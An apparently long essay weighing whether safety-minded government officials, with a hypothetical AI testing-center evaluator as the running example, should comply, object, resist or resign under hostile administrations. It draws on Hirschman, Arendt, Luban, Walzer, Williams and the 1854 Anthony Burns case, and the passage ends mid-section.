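# Whether safety-minded officials should stay or resign under governments hostile to their aims

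## The options open to an official

Governments employ specialists to find and reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but an election may bring in leaders who do not share that aim. The specialists can then carry out the new policy, argue against it from inside government, secretly obstruct it, or leave, with or without publicly explaining why. Most writing by scholars and former officials on this choice concerns older subjects such as war, civil rights and pollution, but much of it also applies to AI.

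Suppose an evaluator joined the US federal AI testing center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The evaluator hoped to learn whether new models could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. The center has since been renamed twice and is now CAISSI. Its official duties, listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still include testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A manager now tells the evaluator to drop a planned test for loss of control, which the evaluator considers the most important work in the office, and compare American models with Chinese ones instead.

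Here, "safety-minded" means that the evaluator holds the post mainly to reduce serious harm from AI. A "hostile" government opposes this aim, and hostility comes in degrees. The Trump administration describes a race for super intelligence on the White House's AI policy site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, and adds, "We intend to win it." An administration with that priority can still want much of a safety-minded evaluator's work. In 2026 NIST published guidance on handling incidents during the training of advanced systems and sought comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user. The evaluator may agree with part of the job and object to the rest.

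A government hostile to an official's aims can still be legitimate. In *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, the political scientist Marissa Golden (2000) studied how career officials in four US agencies responded to Ronald Reagan's presidency. She begins with an official who has spent a career enforcing pollution law and now works for a president more worried about the burden on industry. Golden quotes a civil servant from earlier research who said, "there's been an election and nobody elected me." The second Trump administration made a version of this argument when it loosened job protections in February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026) reports that the administration cited the president's conclusion that "policy resistance is a significant problem." The argument has force because if officials could veto any policy they disliked,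 elections would change much less than voters have a right to expect. It also has limits, since winning an election does not make an unlawful order lawful or invalidate a test result.

### Hirschman's model

Most writing on the subject borrows its vocabulary from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman considered how people respond when a company's product gets worse or an organization starts to behave badly. They can use exit, meaning that customers buy elsewhere and members leave, or voice, meaning that they complain and try to get the decision changed. Exit is simple and requires no explanation, but managers then have to work out why people left. People who use voice tell managers what is wrong, but this takes more effort, and managers can ignore them.

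Exit can either help or hinder voice. Managers have more reason to listen to a complaint if they believe the person complaining might otherwise leave, but once that person leaves, the organization has one fewer internal critic. A threat to leave is therefore most useful to an objector before anyone carries it out. Hirschman later compared the relation between exit and voice to hydraulics, since pressure that escapes through exit no longer drives voice.

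An official can also lose the leverage of threatening to resign while staying in the job. Wechsler (2013), in *Albert Hirschman's Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, applies Hirschman's book to government ethics and highlights his "official dissenter", a team member whose accepted role is to disagree. Colleagues listen to the dissenter and then proceed as planned. By accepting this role, the dissenter has in effect promised not to resign in protest and make the dispute public, which was the only thing the others had reason to fear.

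A threat to resign gives an official leverage only if the government would mind the departure. Hirschman's thinking started from the Nigerian railways, which hardly improved when customers moved their freight to trucks, because public money covered the losses and the customers most likely to complain had left. He saw the same danger in public schools, whose administrators might have an easier time once the most demanding parents had gone private. A government that wants less safety work may likewise be relieved when a safety-minded evaluator resigns, unless it needs the evaluator for something else. If it wants biological tests that only three people in the office can run, a threat to leave is serious, but a government content to leave the post empty would have little reason to object.

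Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment to the organization that delays exit. A loyal member tolerates decline for longer than personal advantage would justify and, while staying, has a motive to try to fix it. Loyalty strengthens voice only if leaving remains possible, because a member who would never leave has no threat to make. As Wechsler notes, Hirschman also recognized that leaders often encourage loyalty to suppress both complaints and departures.

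Later theorists have argued about how much influence depends on being able to leave. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, people stay loyal because they are "simply powerless to do otherwise." On that view, an official with no other job to go to has little influence, however good their arguments. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that some recent work has gone too far in treating easy exit as the only source of power. Schoppa argues that theorists have overlooked how being unable to leave easily gives people a reason to organize and speak up together. Both points could hold in one office. An evaluator with a company job offer can bargain alone, while a colleague without one may do better by objecting as part of a group.

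Hirschman argues that when a product's quality falls, the first customers to leave may be those who valued it most, because they feel the loss most sharply, provided they have somewhere better to go. When its price rises, by contrast, the customers who leave are those who never valued it much. The same pattern can hurt a public agency. Suppose two evaluators could both move to a private company. Counting pay, purpose and everything else in dollars, the devoted evaluator prefers the government job by $60,000 a year and the less devoted one by $20,000. A pay cut of $30,000 drives out only the less devoted evaluator. Now suppose instead that pay stays the same but the manager cancels the safety tests, which the devoted evaluator counts as a loss of $80,000 and the colleague as a loss of $10,000. The devoted evaluator leaves, and the agency keeps the one less likely to complain about the cancelled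 tests.

A more recent paper, Cameron and de Figueiredo's *Quitting in Protest*, models mathematically when policy-minded officials quit under a president who imposes policy from the center. Moderates are the most likely to quit, because they would rather leave than implicate themselves in policies they dislike. Officials with more extreme views may stay through the presidency in the hope of shaping policy under the next one. If the White House then alternates between extremes, moderates keep leaving, and the agency is left with extreme and underperforming officials. This result comes from a model, not a count of actual resignations, but the model includes what officials expect to happen after the next election, which the two-evaluator example leaves out. An evaluator who thinks the safety tests will return in three years has a reason to wait that a more pessimistic colleague lacks.

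### When leaving does not get you out

An official who resigns over a war still lives in a country at war. Hirschman pointed out that some goods differ in this way from a bad make of car, which a driver can simply give up. Economists call a good "public" when everyone in a community gets it whether they want it or not, as with national defense, and the same is true of public harms.

Hirschman argued that no one can fully exit a public good, so the real choice is between voice from within and voice from without. AI risk is an extreme case. If a poorly tested model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, an evaluator who has resigned is as exposed as one who stayed, though resigning may have eased their conscience. The useful comparison is therefore between what the government will do if the official stays and what it will do if they leave.

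This gives people who care about the outcome a reason to stay long after a dissatisfied customer would have left, but also a convenient excuse. Hirschman thought that officials who claim to be staying to prevent something worse are usually justifying opportunism after the fact, though he allowed that some do speak out at the decisive moment.

### Neglect

Hirschman's three terms leave out the official who neither objects nor leaves nor feels much attachment. Golden covers this case with a fourth term, "neglect", which she took from earlier researchers and adapted to government. Despite the word's everyday meaning, Golden's neglectful official does what the political appointees ask, either because the official has no strong view of the policy or because the appointees' rewards and penalties make it easier to comply. Golden reserves "loyalty" for officials who cooperate out of conviction, because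 they agree with the policy or believe that a civil servant ought to serve whoever wins. Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean a feeling of attachment, which can lead to loud complaint.

Loyalty and neglect can look identical from outside. Two evaluators may drop the same test, one because she has concluded that the decision belongs to elected leaders and the other because he hasn't thought about it. The distinction matters to officials deciding whether to stay, who can easily confuse "I am staying to serve the elected government" with "I am staying because leaving is a nuisance." Wechsler describes something close to neglect in local government, where officials go quiet because they expect speaking up to cost them a lot and change little, so their superiors rarely have to punish anyone.

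Golden's "voice" is much broader than Hirschman's. It includes memos and arguments, but also leaks, deliberate delay and sabotage. That suited a study of how far officials resisted a president. But for an official deciding what to do, arguing with a manager is very different from secretly slowing the manager's project, so it makes sense to treat them as separate options.

### Seven courses of action

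The evaluator whose manager has cancelled the loss-of-control test has at least seven options, running roughly from the most cooperative to the most final.

1. Comply. The evaluator drops the test and does the new work properly, out of either loyalty or neglect in Golden's sense.
2. Object internally. The evaluator tells the manager, and if necessary the manager's superiors, why the test matters, preferably in writing. The decision stays with them.
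3. Refuse one task. The evaluator declines, say, to sign a report that calls a model safe without the missing test, and carries on with everything else. The refusal is open, so the manager can reassign the work or impose discipline.
4. Resist covertly. The evaluator appears to comply while running the test anyway, stalling the new project or passing documents to a journalist. It works only while superiors do not know who is responsible.
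5. Leave quietly. The evaluator takes another job and gives a private reason or none. Wechsler reports Hirschman's regret that most departing officials do this, giving up their voice along with the post.
6. Resign publicly. The evaluator leaves and says why. The political theorist Jennet Kirkpatrick calls leaving in open defiance "resistant exit". In an interview, ASU Now's *Political exits on the rise*, Kirkpatrick argues that it can rally opponents inside and outside an institution. The price is influence from within, and somebody else takes the empty place.
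7. Wait for dismissal. The evaluator keeps objecting or refusing and leaves it to the government to act. This puts the decision, and the need to justify it, on the government's side. It may also preserve a right of appeal, which a person who resigns usually gives up.

An official can try several of these options in turn, but some are hard to reverse. An evaluator who objects in January can still comply, refuse or resign in March, but one who resigns in January can no longer object from inside. An evaluator who is found to have leaked will probably lose their job, and with it the chance to object from inside. Compliance is formally the easiest choice to undo, but an evaluator who has signed four weak reports will find it awkward to explain a refusal to sign the fifth.

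### Four kinds of official

These options do not cost everyone the same. The rules below are American, and they have changed a good deal since January 2025.

Career officials have traditionally had the strongest position, with notice before removal, a chance to reply, and a right of appeal to the federal Merit Systems Protection Board. These protections make open objection, refusal and waiting for dismissal more practical than they would be for most employees. A new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, has weakened the protections for some. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the category covers confidential career posts and those of a "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", and gives their holders different notice and appeal rights. People in these posts remain career and nonpartisan but lose the usual dismissal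 procedures and appeals, according to E&E News' *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*, which cites an official estimate of about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. The White House order that moved the posts, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, gives accountability as the reason and cites a finding that two-thirds of senior federal executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. An evaluator who only runs tests may well fall outside the category, while a division head who writes guidance for industry is more likely to fall within it.

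Probationary staff, who are recent hires still on trial, are in the worst position to challenge their managers, and in a young field they will include many safety specialists. Under a 2025 executive order, a probationary employee's job ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the efficiency of the service. The order also took these employees' appeals away from the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in its *Supplemental Guidance on Probationary Trial Periods* (2025). Since September 2, 2026, OPM has handled a limited form of appeal itself, which its *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* restricts to four groups of employees. A manager who wants to remove a probationary evaluator after an awkward memo may only need to withhold the certification.

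The current government chooses its political appointees and can remove them at will. Golden describes how Richard Nixon and then Reagan picked appointees who agreed with their policies, and how Reagan did this for posts well below cabinet level. An appointee who turns against the president's policies has a weaker claim to stay than a career official does, because the appointee took the job on the understanding that they would advance those policies. But an appointee's objection may get a better hearing, since the president's own team selected them and superiors cannot easily dismiss the objection as sympathy for the other party.

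Part-time advisers, such as a professor who sits on a government panel, usually have a salary elsewhere, so they lose little by leaving. Because they run no tests and sign no decisions, they can withhold only their advice and the use of their name, and they have few ways to obstruct policy covertly. Their choice depends on whether anyone in government is acting on the advice, and whether their presence on the panel makes a policy they oppose look better than it is.

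## The case for staying

In the week after Donald Trump first won the presidency, in November 2016, several American writers told people who feared his presidency that they should work in it. The military historian Richard Kohn wrote to Republican national security experts, many of whom had opposed Trump, that they "must serve" if given the chance. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat thought that fear of how Trump would govern was itself a reason to accept a post. Hennessey (2016), in *The Duty To Serve in Trump's America?*, went further than she had before the election. A former National Security Agency lawyer, she had agreed with a colleague that career lawyers should stay but that political appointees should not lend Trump their names. The day after the vote she called it a duty for reasonable experts to serve "even at the political level, if asked." The law professor Oona Hathaway,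 whose students wanted to know whether they could join national security agencies in good faith, also answered yes, in Just Security's *Work for the Trump Administration?*

All of them attached conditions to staying. Hennessey advised new officials to draft a resignation letter on their first day and keep it in a desk drawer. Hathaway wrote that officials must resign if they receive illegal orders and internal dissent fails. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, reviews the advice from those weeks and finds similar conditions in Douthat and Kohn. Kohn wanted appointees to work out beforehand how they would handle an order that was illegal, immoral "or just plain stupid."

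The essays mix several reasons for staying, any of which can apply when the others don't. An official who stays may change decisions, keep a worse person out of the post, preserve the office's knowledge, or be available if the government changes its mind.

### Changing decisions

Hathaway starts from the size of the government. The executive branch has about 4,000 political appointees and more than two and a half million civilian employees, or over 600 employees for each appointee. Appointees generally know their agencies less well than career staff, and they cannot watch most of the small decisions below them. Junior officials also help draft the options that their superiors choose from, so a harmful option may never reach them. A manager who cancels an evaluator's loss-of-control test may still let the evaluator decide which biological tests to run and how plainly to word the results.

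Hathaway's evidence that staff have this much influence comes from a critic of it. Michael Glennon complained in *National Security and Double Government* that security officials had kept Barack Obama's policies much the same as George W. Bush's. Hathaway expected the same resistance to slow the worst abuses under Trump. But if officials can frustrate a president she supported as well as one she feared, their influence doesn't guarantee good policy. Her argument is strongest for unlawful orders and weaker for lawful policies that an official merely dislikes.

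In Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (January 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok made a narrower case for staying, for officials who slow or resist bad orders "within lawful channels." They can insist on written instructions, ask an inspector general to investigate, take a dispute to professional responsibility offices, and build alliances that outlast the current appointees. Hathaway and Sarah Weiner had published a longer list of such tactics just before Trump's first inauguration, in Just Security's *Dissenting from Within the Trump Administration*.

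Staying also preserves the option to resign later. Hathaway thinks that quitting over a specific illegal or repugnant act carries more weight than refusing to serve at all. She adds that in classified work, such a resignation might be the public's only clue that something terrible is happening.

### Who takes the job next

The replacement argument requires only that an official do less harm than the next person would. Hennessey worried about "craven political hacks" taking posts that principled people had abandoned. Benjamin Wittes, the colleague whose earlier advice she had accepted, predicted that lawyers who replaced scrupulous ones would be far less likely to ask whether an order was lawful. There is good reason to expect this, because someone who accepts a job knowing why the last person quit probably minds that reason less.

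Tabarrok extends the worry from one post to a whole institution. He was responding to the resignations of at least six federal prosecutors in Minnesota, whom the Justice Department had pressed to investigate Renee Good's widow instead of the immigration agent who had shot Good dead. Tabarrok admired their integrity but wrote that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection." Economists use "adverse selection" for a process that drives out the better members of a group and keeps the worse, as when a high insurance premium drives away healthy customers and leaves the insurer with sick ones.

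Suppose five of the ten prosecutors in an office would refuse an improper order. If three of those five resign, only two of the remaining seven would refuse, so the share falls from a half to under a third. This happens even if nobody fills the vacancies, so the worry about adverse selection applies in more cases than the replacement argument does. Hirschman similarly argued that an organization's most devoted members may leave first when its quality falls.

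The calculation assumes, however, that all five would have kept refusing if they had stayed. Tabarrok does not take this for granted. He says staying is corrupting because "a steady drip of small compromises depreciates the will." He also grants that a resignation can show the public how serious a matter is, though he doubts that anyone in power would now respond. He offers four questions for officials to ask themselves and favors staying under current conditions, but not as a general rule.

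### Institutional memory

Even a well-meaning successor would not know what the departing official knows. The Minnesota resignations show how losing that knowledge can harm other work. Joseph Thompson, one of the prosecutors who left, was the office's second in command and had overseen a statewide investigation into social services fraud, which was unrelated to the order he refused. *Principled Resignation* (Lubet, 2026) reports that the Minneapolis police chief said his departure was a profound blow to the fraud cases.

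An evaluator's knowledge might include which companies gave full access to their models, which old results turned out to be wrong, and why the office abandoned a test that looks sensible. Good records preserve some of this. The rest is lost when the evaluator leaves, and a later government that wants the work done would have to learn it again.

But experience is useful to whoever runs the office. An evaluator who knows how to make a safety test reliable can do the same for the new comparison with Chinese models, which helps the government carry out its own priorities. Institutional memory is therefore a strong reason to stay only if most of the office's work is still worthwhile.

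### If the government changes its mind

An official may stay through a bad period in the hope that conditions will improve. Before Trump's second term, The Washington Times (2024) reported that former officials advising federal employees mostly told them to stay if they could bear it. One of them, Barbara McQuade, a US attorney until the first Trump administration ousted her, said, "You might just ride it out and see how things go."

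How long an official should wait depends on why the government holds its view. Barno and Bensahel (2016), in *A Moral Guide to Serving in the Trump Administration*, suggest asking whether an objectionable policy comes from inexperience or from ideology. An official can teach an inexperienced team, but has much less hope of persuading one that understands the objection and rejects it. In 2016 Hathaway thought Trump's policy views were unsettled enough for the people around him to matter a great deal. Former State Department official Eliot Cohen gave similar advice, then withdrew it five days later after speaking to a member of Trump's transition team.

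One reason to stay is that officials who leave may be unable to return, even if the government changes course. Peter Feaver, a former Bush White House aide, had signed both of the main letters in which Republican experts opposed Trump. He told *Fortune* (2016) that the signers were "effectively on a blacklist", and he urged people who had not signed to consider taking posts. Nearly three years later, the *Washington Post* counted 149 signers and found that the administration had hired only one, the Middle East expert James Jeffrey (AlterNet, *Trump administration's national security offices hampered by 'blacklisting' of experts who opposed*, 2019). It is unclear from this count how many of the others would have accepted a job. Still, it suggests that an official who resigns with a public attack should not expect to return under the same president. It also means that most of the signers were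 never asked to serve, so the duty to serve "if asked" did not arise for them.

### Edward Loring and Anthony Burns

Edward Loring, a probate judge in Boston, gave an early and eloquent statement of the replacement argument while sending someone into slavery. He had also been a part-time federal commissioner since 1839, taking bail and affidavits. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave commissioners the added duty of returning people who had escaped from slavery. An AI evaluator's job might change in a similar way. The new procedure heavily favored slaveholders. Lubet writes that the accused had no jury and no right to testify, and that a commissioner received $10 for returning someone to slavery but only $5 for finding that the person was free.

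In May 1854 the authorities in Boston arrested Anthony Burns, a clothing store clerk, because Charles Suttle of Virginia claimed to own him. Many Bostonians called on Edward Loring, the commissioner due to hear the case, to resign instead. Loring replied in his ruling, *Decision in the Trial of Anthony Burns*. He addressed the charge that good men should not enforce so cruel a law by asking, "Will those who call the statute merciless commit it to a merciless judge?" People who wanted that, he wrote, were crueler than the statute, because they would take from the fugitive "every alleviation the statute leaves him." He then held that the Fugitive Slave Act was constitutional and granted Suttle the certificate to take Burns away. On June 2 federal troops and marshals marched Burns to the waterfront and put him on a ship.

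Loring did help Burns in ways that a harsher commissioner might not have. Burns's lawyer, Richard Henry Dana, condemned the decision but later testified that Loring had been considerate, according to Stevens's *The Trial of the Commissioner*, an 1856 account otherwise hostile to Loring. Loring had encouraged Burns to defend himself, postponed the hearing twice so that counsel could prepare, and ordered a reluctant marshal to let visitors into the cell to arrange a defense. He had also helped with attempts to buy Burns's freedom.

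Dana also believed that Loring could have freed Burns without defying the law, and published an alternative ruling in a Boston newspaper to show how. Suttle had to prove that the prisoner was the Anthony Burns he claimed and that this man had escaped. He had a Virginia court record of the escape, which the Act required commissioners to treat as conclusive. One witness supported his claim about the prisoner's identity, and many contradicted it. Loring decided the question of identity based on a conversation on the night of the arrest, in which Burns greeted Suttle by name. But in the same conversation, Burns said he had fallen asleep while working on a ship and been carried off by accident, which is not an escape.

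Dana argued that Loring had to accept the whole conversation or none of it, and that Suttle should lose either way. If Loring accepted the Virginia record, he had to exclude the conversation that contradicted it, and Suttle could not prove identity. If he rejected the record, he could admit the conversation, which proved identity but disproved the escape. Loring instead used the conversation for identity alone and the record for everything else. Dana was an advocate, and another judge might have found his reasoning too clever, but it was a serious legal route to a different result.

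Loring's defense fails whether or not Dana was right. If the law left him no choice, a merciless judge would also have sent Burns back, so Loring's mercy made no difference to the outcome that mattered most. If the law did leave him a choice, he failed to use the power to help Burns that his argument for staying depended on. The replacement argument depends on the official acting differently from a successor, but Loring offered a difference in character. The real difference in conduct was a fairer hearing, which is worth something but much less than he implied.

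His argument could also justify carrying out any order, since one can always imagine somebody who would do it more cruelly. Bernhard Lösener, who helped draft the Nuremberg Laws for the Nazi interior ministry, likewise claimed to have softened the harm from inside. Loring noted with approval that the Act confined the work to men of professional standing, but he left out that a respected judge and Harvard lecturer like himself made the procedure look more like justice than a known brute would have.

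Other Bostonians refused to enforce the Act. Charles Sumner, also a commissioner, had announced in advance that he would not execute it, as the abolitionist Wendell Phillips recalled in a speech listed in the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Stone Collection*. On the day Burns was sent back, a police captain resigned in a public letter rather than take part. Abolitionists celebrated him as a hero, according to the National Park Service's *Joseph K. Hayes*, but his resignation did not save Burns. Loring's might not have either, because another commissioner could have taken the case and President Franklin Pierce had committed federal troops to enforcing the law. The case is good evidence against Loring's reason for staying, but much weaker evidence that leaving would have worked.

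### A worked comparison

Suppose an official does 10 units of good a year, and a successor would do 4. Staying also makes the government look more respectable, which does 3 units of harm. Staying is therefore worth 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 units. The official could do 5 units of good in an outside job, so they should leave. But if the government would leave the post empty, there is no successor's work to subtract, so staying is worth 7 units and the official should stay.

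| | A successor takes over | The post stands empty |
|---|---|---|
| Official's work | 10 | 10 |
| Successor's work | −4 | 0 |
| Legitimacy lent to the government | −3 | −3 |
| **Value of staying** | **3** | **7** |
| Value of the outside job | 5 | 5 |
| Better choice | Leave | Stay |

The comparison is fair only if it treats the outside job the same way. Somebody else might have taken that job and done 3 units of good in it. If those 3 units haven't already been subtracted from the 5, the official's move adds only 2, and staying is better even with a successor waiting. Likewise, the 3 units for legitimacy should include only the harm the official's name does beyond what the successor's would do.

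The chance that the government will change its mind can also make staying the better choice. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that it will reverse course during the year, and that having an experienced official in place would then be worth another 12 units. On average this adds 3 units, raising the value of staying from 3 to 6, just above that of the outside job. But officials who already want to stay can easily persuade themselves that the chance is that high.

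Officials know more about the figure for their own work than about the others. An evaluator can list the tests that went ahead and the reports that changed last year because of something they did. But the 10 is partly a forecast, and it may be too high, because a hostile government may allow less next year and most people overrate their own importance. An evaluator with an outside job offer also knows that job's duties and salary, but not how much good it will do.

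The 4 for the successor is mostly a guess, because officials seldom know who will replace them, though recent appointments to similar posts offer a clue. The 3 for legitimacy is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe how the government would have looked without that official. This number is probably close to zero for a junior tester unknown to the public, and larger for a famous scientist or a political appointee. Wittes called accepting a political appointment "an act of affiliation", but did not think the same of taking a career job.

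The chance that the post would stand empty is easier to estimate. The official can get a rough idea of it by counting how many of the office's recent vacancies the agency has filled. In the original example, with no change of mind, the expected value of staying is 5 when that chance is one half, the same as the outside job, so the official should stay if the chance is higher.

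## The case for leaving

Comparing an official with a likely successor leaves out whether the official does wrong by taking part at all. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that many Germans had avoided this question while serving the Nazi state. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964, republished by The Montréal Review in 2023), she replied to officials who claimed after the war that they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Her account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps, had recently drawn furious criticism, some of it from people who thought that nobody could judge such officials without having been there.

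### Obedience as support

Arendt starts from the fact that no ruler can do anything alone. A child who refuses to cooperate is helpless, but when officials refuse, the ruler is helpless. She concludes that an adult who "obeys" a government is really supporting it, and should be asked "Why did you support?" On this view, an official's private disapproval makes no difference, because the government gets the same work either way.

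She gave a similar answer to officials who said that somebody else would have done the job. She agreed that a bureaucracy makes each person replaceable, like a cog in a machine. But a court tries a person for what he did, even if someone else would have done it, and it can ask why he became a cog or remained one.

Many officials had also argued that when every choice is bad, one has a duty to choose the lesser evil. Arendt objected that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil." The Nazis had introduced measures against Jews gradually, and people went along with each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. An evaluator could make the same mistake with far less at stake. If an office runs five safety tests and the evaluator gives up one to save the other four, then another to save three, and so on, only one test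 will be left after four concessions that each looked reasonable.

Arendt knew that critics would accuse her of "germ-proof moralism", or caring more about clean hands than about politics. She also replied that political responsibility requires at least a little political power. People who have none can withdraw without being irresponsible, and she thought it took some honesty to admit to having none. The Germans who refused to take part had asked whether they could live with themselves afterwards, and had not expected to improve the world. She added that if enough people withdrew their support, even without rebelling, no such government could survive.

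These replies work better for some officials than for others. An evaluator who could still save the biological tests cannot use powerlessness as an excuse. Mass withdrawal works only if many officials leave, and one person's departure usually has little effect on a government. The remaining argument, that some acts are impossible to live with, doesn't depend on what anyone else does. It gives an official a reason to refuse those acts, but it doesn't settle whether dropping a safety test is one of them.

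### Luban and Wittes on serving Trump

A week after the 2016 election, the legal philosopher David Luban applied Arendt's argument to the incoming administration in *The Case Against Serving*, published in Just Security. Two conservative friends who were horrified by Trump had told him that the president-elect's team had approached them about jobs. Luban described a "nightmare scenario" in which the president used the government to go after his political opponents. He advised that if this happened, nobody should join the administration and those already in it should leave.

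Luban thought that people who joined such a government hoping to restrain it would change without noticing. In his account, the work is absorbing and most colleagues are decent, so the newcomer assumes they wouldn't do anything indecent. The true believers down the hall make everyone else feel moderate. The newcomer wins a few arguments, loses more, and accepts the losses as fair because there was a proper discussion. Eventually he may publicly defend a decision he privately opposed. Luban also advised employees who had no part in any wrongdoing to leave if they could afford to, because their presence made the government look normal.

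Luban's advice was conditional, however. If the nightmare did not come about, he found the argument for serving "compelling". Officials would then have to watch for particular orders they must refuse, such as torture or mass deportation. Luban borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who accepts bad compromises when they are the only way to limit harm but rules out "rotten" ones, which involve taking part in an assault on human dignity. Refusing a rotten compromise might mean resigning or only declining the task.

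Luban later became more favorable to staying. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), he tests Arendt's claims against the careers of two lawyers who stayed in the Nazi government, Bernhard Lösener and Helmuth James von Moltke, and finds her position too stark and simple. The regime would collapse if everyone went home, he writes, but very few people will. He thinks staying can be right if officials have enough room for maneuver and keep using it, but that those who stay and grow complacent have made the wrong choice. He also suspects that arguing back helps keep an official's judgment sound, since a person who has objected aloud will find it embarrassing to give in later.

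Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the national security site Lawfare, thought whether to serve under Trump depended on the kind of job. In *Reflections on Service in a Trump Administration* (2016), he called a political appointment an act of affiliation, because the president steers an agency through appointees, and taking the job partly submerges one's own political identity in the president's. He thought this should stop most decent people from accepting. He made exceptions for people with enough public standing that their threat to resign would worry the president, and he objected less to jobs in departments like Agriculture, where Trump had promised nothing repugnant. He thought anyone who accepted had to be ready to resign publicly within three months.

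Career lawyers, by contrast, worked for the government whoever ran it, and Wittes urged them to stay. People who had not yet joined were free to look elsewhere, since nobody has a duty "to seek out grenades on which to fall." The same distinction applies to AI. Someone the president picks to run AI policy takes on the president's aim of winning a race, while an evaluator hired on merit does not.

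Luban's 2016 advice and Wittes's conflict directly on career staff who have no part in any abuse. Clark quotes Wittes as holding that such a worker "should suffer no taint" from policies to which he or she was not immediately a party. Luban, following Arendt, thought that even these workers support the government by participating in it. Wittes seems closer to the truth for an ordinary elected government, which also pays pensions and inspects food. If everyone on the payroll supported everything it did, "support" would no longer distinguish the person who drafted a cruel order from staff who had nothing to do with it.

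### Many hands

An order to end safety tests might pass from a White House adviser to an agency head, a lawyer, a division chief and finally the evaluator who switches off the software. Each can say somebody else was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that the usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organization as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility.

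Thompson prefers to hold individuals responsible. In his account, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) shows that more people meet these conditions than one might expect, provided the outcome is described narrowly enough. Perhaps no single person caused all the damage from a huge oil spill, but somebody may have skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance excuses less than officials often hope, because a competent official should anticipate common failures. Junior staff can also be responsible, and according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson judges them by what an average official could have achieved in the same position.

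An evaluator therefore cannot escape responsibility by citing a superior's orders. But Thompson's method weakens the case for resigning, because it attaches responsibility to particular acts. An evaluator who openly refuses to sign a misleading report, and does honest work on everything else, has not caused the misleading report. Evaluators may have other reasons to leave, but they don't need to resign to escape blame for everything the agency does.

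Sharing a task can also dull the conscience. In *Political Action* (1973), the political theorist Michael Walzer discusses the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges so that none of them knows who fired a fatal shot. He sees no harm in this if the execution is just and the men merely feel bad about it. But if a man believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part for some overriding reason, and finds the blanks comforting, Walzer doubts that his belief was serious. The same could be said of an evaluator who objects to a report but feels better because six other people edited it.

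### Dirty hands

Walzer's main subject is the leader who does wrong because the alternative is worse. In one example, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a corrupt local party boss. In another, a new leader orders torture, which he has always condemned, to find bombs that will soon explode in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks each may be doing the right thing but is still guilty of a wrong. He says we want the candidate to make the deal precisely because the candidate has scruples about it.

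It sounds contradictory to say that someone is guilty for making the right deal, and many utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, think it is. They allow only that feeling guilty about breaking a good rule may be useful, because it keeps people from breaking it too readily. Walzer answers that guilt could not survive this explanation, because someone who believed the feeling was only a useful habit would have no reason to go on feeling it.

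The problem of dirty hands is usually used to argue for staying, since an official who accepts the guilt of compromising can get something done. But Walzer also says that people probably have a right to avoid posts in which they might have to do terrible things. The politicians in his examples chose such posts and had supporters counting on them, and he says the examples do not show what it is like to fall into the dilemma. An evaluator who joined to test models, and whose job changed after an election, has fallen into it. She never promised anyone that she would compromise, so she is freer to leave than a candidate mid-campaign.

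### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended refusal with an invented example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a newly qualified chemist with small children and poor health, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, another man will take the job and pursue the research with greater zeal. If only the consequences matter, George should accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly.

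Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. The calculation treats George's opposition as one more preference to weigh against the rest, but it is one of the commitments he has built his life around. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams called this an attack on integrity. His objection directly challenges the replacement argument, which implies that George should take the bad job because he would do it less effectively than the person who would otherwise get it.

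The natural reply is that George is being self-indulgent. If his rival develops a deadlier weapon, its victims will have suffered so that George could keep his conscience clean. Hennessey made a similar argument about Trump's government in 2016, writing in a passage Clark quotes that staying home "to satisfy ideals of personal integrity" would not make the world safer.

Williams later answered that the charge applies only to people who are focused on their own virtue. If George refuses because of what nerve gas does to people, he is thinking about them. This clears George of vanity but does not help the victims, and Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion example, a traveler called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself; otherwise all twenty will die. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. The good that Jim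 can do is immediate and almost certain, whereas the good that George can do depends on a guess about how hard another chemist would work. Most officials who stay to limit damage rely on a similar guess, with the important difference that much of their daily work may be worth doing.

### Drafting the annex

Most officials contribute to a policy that somebody else chose, unlike Jim and George, who would do the deed themselves. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin call this complicity. In a passage that Luban quotes, they say its blameworthiness depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much the help contributes, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

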